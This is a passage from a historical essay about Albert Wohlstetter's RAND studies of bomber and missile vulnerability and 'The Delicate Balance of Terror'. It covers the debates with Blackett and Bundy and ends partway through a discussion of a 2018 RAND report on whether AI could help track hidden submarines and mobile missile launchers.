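# Albert Wohlstetter's "The Delicate Balance of Terror" and the Question of Whether AI Threatens Second-Strike Nuclear Forces

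## How RAND measured the vulnerability of American bombers, 1951–1956

Nuclear deterrence is the effort to prevent an attack by convincing a potential attacker that devastating retaliation would follow. The threat is not credible if the attack would destroy the weapons needed to retaliate. Strategists therefore distinguish a first strike, a nuclear attack made before the opponent has used nuclear weapons, from a second strike, retaliation with whatever forces remain. A first strike is usually a counterforce attack, aimed at the opponent's nuclear forces rather than its cities, because an attacker who destroys those forces has little retaliation to fear. Survivability is a nuclear force's ability to retaliate after such an attack.

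Albert Wohlstetter (1913–1997), an American mathematical logician, began studying whether nuclear forces could survive an attack in 1951. He worked at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California whose main client was the US Air Force, and started with aircraft and their runways. He presented his conclusions to the public in "The Delicate Balance of Terror", an essay of 1958–59. Since 2018 researchers have returned to the problem, asking whether artificial intelligence could help one state find another's hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers.

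### The basing study

In the early 1950s only aircraft could deliver American nuclear weapons over long distances. The Strategic Air Command (SAC), which operated the Air Force's long-range bombers, planned a force for 1956 that consisted mostly of about 1,600 B-47s, including a reconnaissance version. The B-47 was a medium jet bomber that could reach a target 1,750 nautical miles away (about 3,200 km) and return, but Soviet industrial targets lay between 3,300 and more than 6,000 nautical miles from bases in the United States. The Air Force therefore planned to keep most of the bombers on 30 American bases in peacetime and, once war broke out, to send nearly all the combat-ready medium bombers to fight from about 70 bases overseas.

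The Air Force asked RAND how SAC should choose those bases. Wohlstetter worked on the question with the economists Fred Hoffman and Henry Rowen and the engineer Robert Lutz. In *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*, Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954) argued that a base's merits depended on its distance to its targets, to favourable points for entering Soviet defences, to its source of supply, and to the places from which Soviet forces could attack it.

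Of the four distances, distance to the target was the most expensive to increase. The B-47 had an unrefuelled radius of 1,750 nautical miles. Using tanker aircraft to extend it to 3,600 miles tripled the cost of the system. At 4,200 miles the system cost five times as much as at the unrefuelled radius, and at 5,200 miles ten times as much. Costs rose in steps because each extension needed another tanker, and each additional tanker added less distance than the one before. Refuelling on the ground was far cheaper. A refuelling base added about 15 per cent to the three-year cost of a wing, the unit that typically filled one base.

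The second distance also favoured bases near the Soviet Union. The short routes from America came in from the north, where Soviet commanders could mass their fighters. Bombers using airfields around the Soviet periphery could enter from several sides. From the south they could fly in darkness without a long detour, and the team expected Soviet interceptors to be much weaker at night. Supply mildly favoured bases in America, since running a wing from overseas raised its peacetime cost by more than half.

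The fourth distance changed the calculation because the bases from which American crews could most cheaply reach Soviet factories were also the ones Soviet crews could most cheaply reach. A third of the planned overseas operating bases were within reach of Soviet light bombers, and all were within the unrefuelled radius of Soviet medium bombers. About five-sixths were within 100 miles of the sea, where radar would give little notice of a raid. Bombers on those fields would have no time to escape, and they would face the same danger after every mission.

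To see how the four distances combined, the team compared four ways of basing the same bombers. Two kept the aircraft overseas in wartime, either at advanced bases close to Soviet territory or at intermediate bases further back. The other two kept them in the United States and extended their range, one by refuelling them in the air from tankers and the other by refuelling them on the ground during brief stops at overseas airfields. Counting only the cost of getting through to the targets, a summer campaign to destroy 80 per cent of a Soviet industrial target system cost 3.2 times as much with air refuelling as with ground refuelling.

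The team then added Soviet attacks on the bases, including those in the United States. Wohlstetter and his colleagues estimated that a single high-altitude mass strike in 1956, with 120 bombs aimed at SAC, could knock out 75 to 85 per cent of the medium bombers in the United States. With adequate warning, the estimated loss fell below 20 per cent, because most of the aircraft would have taken off before the bombs arrived. But many of the American bases were too close to the edge of the planned radar network for SAC to count on that warning.

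If the Air Force left its bombers on the ground but added bases, the Soviet Union could assign more bombs to them, and if crews spread the aircraft around a field, a larger bomb would cover the greater distance. The success of an evacuation before the bombs fell depended much less on the size of the Soviet stockpile. The team therefore recommended keeping the bombers at American bases well inside the radar network, evacuating them faster, and sending them to war through many overseas refuelling stops. A bomber would spend only two or three hours on the ground near Soviet territory. Feints, irregular schedules and dummy aircraft would make it hard for a Soviet planner to know which airfields were worth bombing.

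In the final comparison, this system was the cheapest way to destroy the targets under Soviet attack. Advanced overseas bases came second if the Soviet Union committed only 30 bombs of 100 kilotons and 200 bombers against SAC. If it committed 120 bombs and 400 bombers, the cost of using advanced bases rose to that of the air-refuelled system. Intermediate bases did worst because they combined long flights with nearly the same exposure to atomic attack as advanced bases.

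Most of the campaigns behind this ranking tested only one set of targets, Soviet industry, and the team conceded that overseas operating bases had advantages against targets that changed quickly. But several simplifications favoured the lower-ranked systems, so they did not weaken the ranking. The air-refuelling costs, for example, left out the bombers that would fail to meet their tankers. The ranking was less secure in its assumption that money was scarce, so that any dollar spent on a tanker could not be spent on a bomber.

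### The missile and the shelter

Evacuating the bombers required hours of warning, which a ballistic missile attack would not allow. Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954), in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*, calculated that about 150 Soviet intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) could destroy over 80 per cent of SAC's bombers. Improved radars might give two and a half to three minutes' notice. They proposed putting the aircraft in underground shelters to take advantage of the missiles' inaccuracy.

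Their reasoning turned on two lengths. The lethal radius is the distance within which an explosion destroys the target. The circular error probable, or CEP, is the radius of the circle around the aiming point in which half the missiles land. The chance that one missile destroys one small target is then:

P = 1 − (1/2)^((lethal radius ÷ CEP)²)

A 500-kiloton warhead had a lethal radius of about 17,400 feet against a bomber in the open. With a CEP of three nautical miles, or about 18,200 feet, the ratio of lethal radius to CEP was close to one, and P, the probability of destroying the bomber, was a little under one half. A shelter built to resist a blast pressure of 55 pounds per square inch would cut the lethal radius to about 3,600 feet and P to less than 3 per cent. A shelter that only the crater or its lip could destroy would cut the radius to 600 feet and P to less than one in a thousand.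 Nobody yet knew whether engineers could build the stronger shelter, or what it would cost.

The square in the formula helps an accurate attacker just as much. Wohlstetter and Hoffman considered a 25-megaton bomb dropped from a manned aircraft, with a CEP of 1,500 feet and a lethal radius of 1,800 feet against even the toughest shelter. One such bomb would on average destroy 33 of the 65 aircraft on a base. The shelters therefore protected against inaccurate missiles but not accurate bombers. Wohlstetter and Hoffman expected even that protection to last only until about the end of the 1960s, when missiles with larger warheads and better accuracy might make the same sheltered force vulnerable.

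The paper also contains the strategic argument that the long basing report had mostly left out. If neither side can protect its forces, striking first is the only defence, and each side runs a risk by waiting. Wohlstetter and Hoffman wrote that an invulnerable SAC would deter, while "a vulnerable SAC is an urgent invitation". Protecting the forces removes the pressure to strike first and leads to what strategists call strategic stability, in which no nuclear state has a strong incentive to strike first, escalate in a crisis or enter an arms race.

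### The simulated attacks of 1956 and 1961

In September 1956 Wohlstetter, Hoffman and Rowen completed a second large study, RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's*, which treated bombers and missiles together. They measured deterrence by how much of the force could still strike after an attack, rather than by the usual comparison of the two air forces before a war. One obsolete bomber over an airfield could destroy dozens of modern ones, so an advantage held before the war might be gone an hour later. To estimate how much would survive, the team used map exercises that followed Soviet raids along particular routes, altitudes and winds.

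The simplest raid for 1961 gives the defenders almost every advantage. Some 500 heavy bombers carrying one-megaton bombs fly direct routes and cross the Distant Early Warning line, a radar chain then under construction across the far north of the continent. The radars detect them, and they take more than four hours on average to fly from the line to SAC's bases. Even with an optimistic kill rate for the American defences, about 120 bombers reach their bomb release points. By then, only 12 per cent of SAC's aircraft have left ready for combat.

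The figure was low because most of SAC's force needed many hours to get into the air with full crews and working bombing systems. Bombers could escape sooner without these, but they would land at scattered fields, short of fuel, parts and sometimes weapons, and a second Soviet wave could find them there. If SAC managed to keep a third of its force on constant alert, the most that planners hoped for, slightly more than a third would get away combat-ready.

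A more careful attacker would avoid the radar line. RAND credited the Soviet Bear, a long-range turboprop bomber, with enough range by 1960 to fly around the line and approach from the south. In a raid by 300 Bears, more than half of SAC's bases have less than an hour's warning. With no bombers on alert, slightly more than 30 per cent survive and only a few per cent leave combat-ready. If a third of the bombers are on alert but need an hour to take off, at most 15 per cent of SAC survives in fighting condition. If they need only 15 minutes, nearly all of them survive, but nearly all of the other two-thirds are lost.

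Missiles cut the time further. The team simulated a salvo of 250 ICBMs, with one-megaton warheads and a CEP of five nautical miles, against a SAC with a third of its aircraft on 15-minute alert. Fewer than half of the missiles had to work for the attack to damage about 70 per cent of the bombers and tankers. America's planned ICBMs would not solve the problem by themselves, because 24 Soviet missiles could be expected to destroy 80 per cent of the first 120 if they stood unsheltered in three complexes.

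The results were worse in the exercises for 1956. In one, 148 Soviet bombers fly through gaps in radar coverage at low altitude and destroy 95 per cent of the American aircraft. In another, 56 bombers, most of them approaching one at a time to look like ordinary unidentified traffic, destroy or damage 86 per cent of SAC's bombers.

All these percentages depend on the forces RAND assigned to the Soviet side. The team used intelligence estimates or lower figures, and allowed for navigation errors, aborted flights and bombs that failed. The 1961 results still rested on forecasts made in 1956, including forecasts of missiles the Soviet Union had not yet built. The sneak raids would also have required Soviet leaders willing to risk their country on their assessment of gaps in American radar. RAND did not think an attack was imminent, and it distinguished intentions from capabilities, but its staff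 doubted that uncertainty alone would deter an enemy. In 1941 Japanese planners had debated whether the odds of success at Pearl Harbor were 60 to 40 or 40 to 60, and Japan attacked even though most of them favoured the lower figure.

The team proposed some fifty measures in four groups. The first would force the Soviet Union to send a larger raid, and the second would improve the warning system. The third would speed up SAC's response, and the fourth would give surviving aircraft alternate airfields and the communications to organise a counterattack. Each group depended on the others. For instance, spreading SAC over more bases would force an attacker to use more aircraft, which radar operators were more likely to recognise as a raid. The bases would still be vulnerable, and the warning would help only if crews could take off in time.

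A network of detectors around SAC's bases, which would report the first nuclear explosion to all the other bases, was one of the cheap measures, with an initial cost of about $3 million. Shelters against missiles cost far more and made up most of a $1.75 billion group of measures over six years. The whole programme came to about 5 per cent of planned spending on SAC and its defence. The team took no position on how large the bomber force should be, but at every size they examined, they found it worth spending about that share to ensure that a significant part of the force would survive an attack.

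### What the Air Force accepted

The Air Force acted on the first study before the full report appeared. According to *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski, 2009), many officers resisted the findings at first, and Wohlstetter's team spent several months briefing them. By late 1953 the Air Force had accepted the main conclusion and begun planning to move SAC's primary bases to the continental United States. Wohlstetter's team therefore renamed the plan they had criticised the "formerly programmed" system in the 1954 report.

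RAND had found that refuelling bombers on the ground was the cheapest system for a fixed budget, but the Air Force chose tankers. Vick and Ashby give three reasons in *Winning the Battle of the Airfields*, a history of RAND's air-base research that RAND published in 2021. First, Air Force leaders did not treat their budget as fixed. They thought the bomber force mattered so much to the government that money for tankers would follow, and Vick and Ashby judge that they were right. Second, the Soviet hydrogen bomb had made the overseas fuel stops more vulnerable. Third, General Curtis LeMay, who commanded SAC, wanted more of the larger B-52 bombers and did not want to depend on foreign bases.

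Wohlstetter wanted to keep the overseas bases, although some readers thought he wanted to abandon them. In 1960, he called them "indispensable" in *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases*, a reply in Air & Space Forces Magazine to an Air Force general who had defended them.

Particular changes are harder to attribute to the second study, because several of the measures were already under way. When it appeared, the Air Force planned to expand SAC from 29 home bases to 55 and hoped to put a third of the bombers on alert. According to Vick and Ashby, the government ultimately chose to protect the bombers with early warning, interceptor aircraft, ground alert and dispersal. Zarate and Sokolski report that officials eventually adopted many of RAND's recommendations, some slowly. They were slow to adopt "Fail-Safe", under which bombers would take off on ambiguous warning, fly to set points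 and turn back unless they received an explicit order to go on. The engineer Paul Weidlinger, working with the team, also designed an underground missile silo that could withstand 200 pounds per square inch, several times what planners had thought possible.

RAND published one of these histories, and admirers of Wohlstetter edited the other. The original reports support a more modest version of the claim. RAND's 1956 study cites analyses by the Air Defense Command and the Air Staff that also found SAC open to a devastating attack. According to the 1954 report, SAC had its own evacuation plan and the Air Force was already moving some bombers towards the recommended system. RAND contributed a comparison of whole systems that counted both the cost of reaching the target and the losses on the ground, and it persuaded Air Force leaders that the problem was urgent. Zarate and Sokolski also credit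 Wohlstetter's team with coining the terms "first strike" and "second strike". The two large studies were Top Secret, however, so most people outside the government first encountered their reasoning in the essay of 1958–59.

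## The 1958–59 essay and the dispute over how delicate the balance was

By 1958 both the United States and the Soviet Union had hydrogen bombs and aircraft to carry them. Many Western politicians and writers thought this had made general war nearly obsolete, since whoever started one would perish along with the victim. Wohlstetter (1958) rejected this view in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, calling it a theory of automatic deterrence. He listed Winston Churchill, Henry Kissinger, George Kennan and the British physicist Patrick Blackett among those who held some form of it. His RAND paper is dated November 1958, and *Foreign Affairs* printed a shorter version in January 1959.

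A year earlier the Soviet Union had launched Sputnik, and Washington had responded by speeding up its bomber and missile programmes. Wohlstetter thought this response confused deterrence with matching the enemy's ability to strike first. "To deter an attack means being able to strike back in spite of it," he wrote. As in RAND's 1956 study, he judged a deterrent by the forces that would survive a first strike.

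Wohlstetter also objected that Western writers imagined Soviet bombers attacking in a mass over the Arctic, straight through the Distant Early Warning line, perhaps after days of visible troop movements. He called these "Western-preferred Soviet strategies" because a Soviet planner free to choose would rank them near the bottom. The Foreign Affairs version (Wohlstetter 1959) omits the sentence that introduced the label but keeps the argument.

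### Ten bombers and one squadron

The journalist Richard Rovere had written that even if the Russians had ten thousand missiles and the Americans only ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers, aggression would appeal only to an insane adventurer. Wohlstetter replied that Rovere had assumed the ten bombs would arrive. He argued that even if each bomber stood at a separate site, in a shelter that could survive anywhere outside the lip of the bomb crater, its chance of surviving the attack would be about one in a million, allowing for missiles that failed or missed. The chance that any of the ten survived would be about one in a hundred thousand.

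He did not print his inputs, but they can be reconstructed from Rovere's numbers. Ten thousand missiles against ten shelters is a thousand missiles per shelter. If each missile has a probability p of destroying its shelter, the bomber survives with probability (1 − p)^1000, which is one in a million when p is about 1.4 per cent. Quite poor missiles would therefore be enough. But the bomber's chance of survival is very sensitive to p. RAND's 1954 paper on missile attack had put p below one in a thousand for a shelter of this strength. By that paper's formula, the bomber would have nearly an even chance of surviving all thousand missiles. Wohlstetter's figure therefore requires larger or more accurate weapons than RAND had assumed four years earlier.

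Buying more bombers would not solve the problem either, because the attacker could respond more cheaply. A squadron of heavy bombers, with its tankers and other equipment, cost perhaps half a billion dollars over five years. A Soviet intercontinental missile that could destroy it on the ground cost perhaps $16 million. Wohlstetter reduced this ratio of about 31 to one to some ten to one to allow for missiles that failed or missed, in effect assuming about three missiles per squadron. Spreading the force over more bases helped only up to a point, because each new base cost far more than the extra weapon needed to hit it.

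### The six hurdles

Wohlstetter described six hurdles that a retaliatory weapon had to clear to count toward deterrence, and surviving an attack was only one of them.

- **Peacetime operation.** The force must run for years at a bearable cost and without accidents or false alarms that make it politically intolerable. Missiles carried by truck along European roads would struggle here, because allied governments would worry about them.
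- **Survival.** Bombers on ground alert deep inside a radar network did well against enemy bombers, much less well against intercontinental missiles, and badly against missiles launched from the sea.
- **Decision and communication.** Someone with authority must decide to retaliate, and the order must reach the crews.
- **Range.** The weapon must reach enemy territory with enough fuel to complete its mission, which was still a problem for most of SAC's bombers.
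- **Active defences.** It must then get past fighters and anti-aircraft missiles.
- **Sheltered targets.** Five half-megaton weapons with an average accuracy of two miles might destroy half the population of an unsheltered city of 900,000. If the inhabitants had shelters that resisted 100 pounds per square inch, the same result would take about 60 weapons. Deep rock shelters might push the number above a thousand.

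Polaris, the submarine-launched missile that the US Navy was then developing, shows why Wohlstetter refused to name a best weapon. Because submarines move and hide, Polaris had a particular advantage in surviving an attack. But it also had severe communication problems, since an enemy could jam long-distance radio or destroy the centres that would send the order, leaving surviving crews armed but without instructions. The missile was also small, so it could carry few decoys to confuse the defences, and its light payload and poor accuracy would make it less effective if the Soviet population had shelters.

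A year later, in *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, Wohlstetter and his colleague Henry Rowen (1959) questioned even the submarine's ability to survive. They pointed out that an enemy facing a small number of moving platforms could concentrate on tracking them, and that a platform's first launch might reveal its position before it had fired the rest of its missiles. They still thought Polaris extremely promising, but they did not accept that movement alone would take a country out of the arms race. RAND researchers returned to that doubt in 2018 with AI in mind.

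### The gun duel and the risk of accidents

Wohlstetter used the gun duel in an old Western to describe a situation in which each side could destroy the other's retaliatory forces and society with an opening blow. The side that shot first might escape unharmed, while waiting would leave it little hope of survival, so a war could begin even if neither side wanted one.

He gave no formula, but the reasoning fits in a line. Let R be the damage a government expects from retaliation if it strikes first, L the damage it expects if the other side strikes first, and p the probability that the other side will do so. A government that cares only about limiting its losses will strike when

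R < p × L

In the gun duel, R is close to zero, so even a small suspicion is enough. If both sides protect their forces, R rises for each, and p falls because each has less reason to expect an attack.

Protecting the force through higher alert, dispersal and mobility discourages a deliberate attack but makes an accidental war somewhat more likely. Wohlstetter cited accidents involving B-47s that year in Morocco and South Carolina, and worried about individuals low in the chain of command and governments that misread an ambiguous signal. He wanted measures that reduced the risk of accident without making the force easier to destroy, such as SAC's fail-safe procedure. Under the alternative, bombers would fly on to their targets unless someone recalled them, and a single crew that missed the message after a false alarm could start the war.

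Wohlstetter objected to Thor and Jupiter, the intermediate-range missiles that the United States was preparing to station with its European allies, partly because they could not be recalled after launch. A government would therefore need much clearer evidence of an attack before firing one, and two governments would have to agree. The sites would have little warning. Soviet forces could deliver perhaps 50 to 100 times as much explosive yield on nearby bases as on the United States, with more than twice the accuracy. Crews could not keep liquid oxygen in the missiles for long periods, and according to press reports the planned sites had no bomb-resistant shelters.

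Thor and Jupiter would therefore add little to retaliation, though they could do great harm in a surprise attack. Wohlstetter warned that Soviet leaders might take such missiles as a sign that the West meant to strike first. In the inequality above, the missiles would raise p for Soviet leaders but raise R little.

### Whose uncertainty deters

Wohlstetter disagreed with some military writers who found Western ignorance about Soviet missiles reassuring. They reasoned that if Western experts did not know how many missiles the Soviet Union had, or how accurate they were, a surprise attack must be too uncertain to attempt. Wohlstetter answered that Soviet planners did not share this uncertainty because they knew their own missiles. He added that they worked behind secrecy that a democracy could not match, and that they could study American forces at leisure and choose when to attack. He recalled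 a British commander in the Far East who, four days before Pearl Harbor, had found "a reassuring state of uncertainty in Japan".

Blackett had won a Nobel Prize and helped to found operational research, the scientific study of military operations. He was an easy target for the essay because his 1956 book had doubted that a hydrogen bomb could fit on an intercontinental missile. He replied in the magazine Encounter in April 1961. *Nuclear Deterrence* (Basrur, 2014) compares Blackett's case with Wohlstetter's point by point. Blackett agreed that the attacker's uncertainty was what mattered, but thought there was plenty of it. He argued that an attack large enough to disarm the United States would need preparations, such as readying civil defence, and that Soviet leaders could not be confident that American intelligence would miss them all.

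The attacker would also have to fire a great many missiles almost at once and know exactly where every target was, including the aircraft that moved. According to Basrur's *Deterrence, Second Strike and Credibility* (2014), Blackett argued that even if the strike were 90 per cent successful, the surviving weapons could kill millions. Wharton's article on the morality of deterrence, *Nuclear Deterrence by Bluff* (1962), quotes Blackett's complaint that nobody had shown the Soviet Union could manage a "near 100 per cent effective first strike".

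Wohlstetter had already addressed timing by pointing out that missile flight times are easy to calculate, so a planner could arrange for warheads to land on Okinawa, Britain, California and Ohio at nearly the same moment. His six hurdles can also be used to answer the 90 per cent figure, since a weapon that survives must still reach its target. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Myth of Overkill* works through a similar case. If an attack hits 90 per cent of a force and only 30 per cent of the remainder works, 3 per cent is left to face the enemy's defences. For a force of 2,000 weapons, that is still 60 hydrogen bombs. Calculations of this kind cannot show whether 60 bombs, or the fraction of them that got through, would be enough to deter the attacker's leaders.

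### How much damage is enough

Wohlstetter and Blackett both cited the Soviet Union's recovery after losing more than 20 million people in the Second World War. Wohlstetter inferred that Soviet leaders might, in some circumstances, accept losses below that number. Blackett concluded instead that a country that remembered such losses would take no avoidable risk of repeating them.

Wohlstetter and Rowen had the better argument against the idea that ten million deaths would always deter. They said deterrence depended on comparative risk, so even Soviet leaders who took such a loss seriously might strike first to avoid a larger one. They imagined a crisis in which Moscow thought an American attack very likely and expected it to kill 150 million people. If retaliation would kill ten million, striking first has the smaller expected loss once the probability of an American attack passes one in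 fifteen. If retaliation would kill 100 million, that probability has to pass two in three. Wohlstetter and Rowen concluded that the threat had to be many times ten million deaths, and clear enough that a frightened government acting on false reports would still see it.

McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, doubted that leaders reason this way. In "To Cap the Volcano", a 1969 Foreign Affairs essay, he wrote that real political leaders would see a decision that brought even one hydrogen bomb down on one of their own cities as a catastrophic blunder. He later used the term "existential deterrence" for the caution that large arsenals produce simply by existing, whatever the exact balance between them. On this view, even a small chance of retaliation is enough to deter an attack.

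Past crises support Blackett and Bundy. By the counts Basrur uses, the Soviet Union had about 2,500 warheads in 1961 and the United States about 22,000. Kennedy discussed a first strike during that year's Berlin crisis but decided against it because he could not be certain of controlling what followed. In 1969 Soviet leaders considered attacking China, which had about 50 warheads, but they also held back. Basrur concludes that the nuclear balance does not affect a state's capacity to deter, and that a second-strike capability as Wohlstetter defined it is unnecessary.

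The first conclusion fits the cases better than the second. As Basrur describes the cases, the stronger side never expected an imminent nuclear attack on itself. So p was low, and Wohlstetter's argument does not predict a first strike when p is low. Basrur also associates Wohlstetter's position with hair-trigger alert, which is hard to reconcile with what Wohlstetter writes about accidents in the essay.

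Philip Green, an American political scientist, objected to the method more than to any particular estimate. In his book *Deadly Logic* (1966), he argued that deterrence theorists had passed off political and moral judgements as scientific findings. The essay *Social Scientists and Nuclear Deterrence* argued that the "Academic Strategists", Wohlstetter among them, relied on the authority of an academic discipline, so that a casual reader would attribute any opposition to bias or ignorance. This criticism applies fairly to the one-in-a-million bomber, since readers could not check it.

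Wohlstetter did acknowledge how wrong estimates could be, noting that the estimated cost of one missile had risen from about $35,000 in 1949 to some $2 million in 1957. His claim that a force must survive in order to retaliate does not depend on any of these figures. He also argued that Soviet leaders might one day find it sensible to strike, which is a political judgement. The essay supports it with plausible scenarios, such as a disastrous defeat in a peripheral war or a revolt spreading from the satellite states.

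### The missile gap

The essay appeared while Americans were arguing about a "missile gap", the fear that the Soviet Union was building intercontinental missiles much faster than the United States. In 1960 the CIA expected 150 Soviet ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961, according to the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The Air Force expected 200, and the Army and Navy expected 50.

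On 21 September 1961 the intelligence agencies sharply cut their estimate of Soviet long-range missile launchers. *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), a secret estimate that the US State Department has since published, put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers and forecast 75 to 125 by mid-1963. The agencies judged that the existing missiles gravely threatened a number of American cities but posed only "a limited threat" to nuclear forces based in the United States. The Air Force's intelligence chief dissented because he believed there had been about 50 launchers in mid-1961 and expected about 250 by mid-1963.

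By these figures, the alarming forecasts of Soviet strength were wrong. RAND's simulated missile attack on SAC for 1961 had used 250 ICBMs, at least ten times what the agencies now believed the Soviet Union had. Wohlstetter gave no number in the essay, but he predicted a vast increase in the attack the Soviet Union could deliver with little warning, and said that at critical points in the 1960s the United States might be unable to deter it. In 1961, at least, the danger was much smaller than he had suggested.

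The second-strike criterion still holds, because it concerns what remains after an attack, not how many missiles the attacker owns in a given year. By this criterion, the Soviet side had a weakness in 1961, because its few missile sites were "soft", meaning that they had little protection against blast. The agencies also found 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within reach of NATO targets in Europe. This supports the warning about bases close to the Soviet Union, but it complicates Basrur's use of the Berlin crisis, since Kennedy had to consider what those missiles could do to his allies. Soviet numbers did not stay low. CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* records that the agency's projections of the 1960s generally tended to underestimate later Soviet force levels.

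### Influence

Admirers and critics agree that the essay shaped how people talk about nuclear forces. Basrur writes that Wohlstetter's views became official American doctrine, and complains that Indian strategists have since adopted the requirement of an assured second strike almost without question. In 1965 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, gave Wohlstetter the Pentagon's highest honour. Zarate and Sokolski write that no one outside the department had received it before.

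The essay's effect on particular weapons is harder to establish. The United States put its land-based missiles in hardened silos and much of its deterrent in submarines, and both choices fit the essay's reasoning. But Wohlstetter described Polaris and Minuteman, the land-based missile that would fill most of those silos, as projects already under way, and he complained that their supporters were promising too much. RAND's work on silos also predates the essay. The essay did not originate these weapons, but it gave officials a public argument for protecting them and a test to apply to them.

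Some readers took a lesson from the essay that Wohlstetter had not taught. The editor of Air & Space Forces Magazine, introducing the 1959 reprint, wrote that deterrent strength "must be overwhelming — not marginal", and rejected the essay's case for spending more on conventional forces. Paul Warnke, who directed arms control under President Carter, said in 1987 that Wohlstetter believed in learning how to fight with nuclear weapons. The British scientist Solly Zuckerman questioned the standing of the RAND strategists as a group. In an exchange in The New York Review of Books over a history of American nuclear strategists, the historian who wrote the book protested that Zuckerman had dismissed them altogether and would count only himself and a few other scientists as experts.

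## The 2018 RAND report on AI and the tracking of mobile missiles

More accurate missiles eventually endangered even hardened shelters and silos, as Wohlstetter and Hoffman had expected in 1954, so planners looked for ways to move and hide their weapons. In the late 1960s, a Pentagon study called STRAT-X considered about 125 ways to base missiles, including on trucks, on canal barges and outside the hulls of slow submarines, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

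The United States came to rely heavily on submarines. The Soviet Union, and later China, also built mobile launchers, which are road or rail vehicles that carry and fire ballistic missiles. Survival, one of the essay's six hurdles, now depended mainly on whether an attacker could find the weapons.

### The Cold War search for hidden forces

In *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, Long and Green (2015) argued that the many strategists who treated mobile forces as almost impossible to target had underestimated American intelligence.

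Their best evidence concerns submarines. Early Soviet missile submarines had to enter the Atlantic to get within range of the United States, which meant passing between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Sound bends toward the depth at which it travels most slowly, so a layer of deep water can carry it for hundreds of miles. The US Navy used this layer to detect submarines with SOSUS, a network of underwater microphones. SOSUS could locate a submarine only roughly, so aircraft and quiet attack submarines then searched the area. Some American crews followed a Soviet submarine for its whole patrol. In 1970 alone, American submarines collided at least three times with the submarines they were trailing.

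The task became harder in the 1970s, when the Soviet Navy introduced submarines whose missiles could reach the United States from waters near their home ports. American crews had to search shallow, defended seas where SOSUS worked poorly. The US Navy added ships that towed long sonar arrays, and it tapped Soviet undersea cables. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, recalled that he could have done "something quite serious" to the Soviet missile submarines at very short notice. No war tested his judgement, and Long and Green take no position on whether an American first strike would have succeeded at any particular time.

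The record on mobile missiles is thinner because much of it is still secret. The Soviet Union deployed the SS-25, a road-mobile intercontinental missile, in 1985. That July, in *National Security Decision Directive 178* (1985), President Reagan ordered the Pentagon to develop a way to attack "relocatable targets". According to an official history of the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, the goal was to destroy at least 50 to 75 per cent of the Soviet force. An attack that met the lower figure would have left half the launchers able to fire.

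Long and Green explain how the search could have worked. An SS-25 and its vehicle weighed about 105 tons, so only certain roads could carry them. The launcher travelled with a command vehicle, a fuel tanker and guards, and American analysts could intercept their radio messages. Satellites could locate a transmission only to within several kilometres. But if analysts could decode the messages and had already matched the Soviet names for launch sites to places on a map, a single report might reveal exactly where a launcher was. The United States also worked on a stealthy drone to watch the launchers continuously, but cancelled it after the Cold War ended. How well any of this worked is unknown. The agency's history has two pages on its work against mobile missiles, but censors removed all of the text.

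The Pentagon's own 1986 report, attached to the *Memorandum From John Douglass of the National Security Council Staff*, described the ability to attack relocatable targets as "limited", with "no quick fix". One plan was for B-52 crews to search known SS-25 operating areas by eye, in daylight. Douglass added that two defence officials were privately embarrassed by how vague the report was. Wilson (2025) noted in the online magazine War on the Rocks that the State Department published the volume containing these papers in August 2025, so Long and Green could not have drawn on it. Because the papers date from early in the effort, they do not rule out later success.

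Sceptics usually pointed to the 1991 Gulf War, when American aircraft flew about 1,500 sorties against Iraq's Scud missile launchers without a confirmed kill. Long and Green replied that nobody had mapped the Scuds' hiding places before the war. Iraqi commanders also sent their orders by landline or courier, which would be difficult for a nuclear force that must respond quickly, and the aircraft carried conventional bombs that had to land close to the target. These are good reasons not to generalise from the Scud hunt, but they do not show that anyone could have found a dispersed force of land-based nuclear missiles.

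AI was first applied to the problem of mobile missiles in 1988, in the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment, a Pentagon project to revise nuclear war plans even during an attack. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) reports that revising the American war plan generally took eighteen months. The project's managers wanted to do it in three days, and to cut the time for assigning weapons to new targets from eight hours to three minutes. According to *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018), the software would have turned reconnaissance data into plans for B-2 bombers to attack mobile launchers. It would have sped up the planning, but other systems would still have had to supply the sightings.

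### Three workshops and three camps

Edward Geist, a historian of Russia by training, and Andrew Lohn, an engineer, asked whether newer AI could succeed where the technology of the 1980s had struggled. RAND published their report in April 2018. It drew on three workshops in May and June 2017 and looked ahead to 2040.

Sixteen people, many of them RAND researchers, attended the opening workshop in Santa Monica. They worked through imagined conflicts, such as one with a China that had matched the American and Russian arsenals, and looked for military uses of AI that nuclear states might want. At the San Francisco workshop, 19 participants from AI research and national security debated whether AI could track retaliatory forces. Fifteen people, including officials from the Army, the Pentagon and the State Department, met in Arlington, Virginia, for the last workshop and discussed what governments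 could do about it.

RAND announced the report under the headline *By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability* (2018). The participants agreed that AI could do this but disagreed about how and why, and the report gives no probability that it will.

Geist and Lohn distinguish three kinds of strategic stability. First-strike stability exists when no state can attack out of the blue without seriously fearing devastating retaliation. Crisis stability depends on leaders being able to prevent or control escalation in confrontations such as those over Berlin and Cuba. Arms race stability exists when neither side could exploit a weakness in the other's forces by building more or better weapons.

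Measures that strengthen one kind of stability can weaken another. A threat of massive, automatic retaliation discourages a surprise attack, but in a crisis it could turn a false alarm into a war. Tracking technology creates a similar problem. The United States wants to be able to find the mobile launchers of a minor nuclear power, while Russia and China fear that the same technology will eventually threaten theirs.

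Geist and Lohn sorted the opinions they heard into three camps. The "Complacents" thought the technical problem was too hard, because even an advanced AI in 2040 would lack the data to follow every launcher and would fail to tell real ones from decoys. Geist and Lohn cautioned that their workshops may have under-represented this camp, because the AI engineers who came were probably more interested in safety than most of their colleagues.

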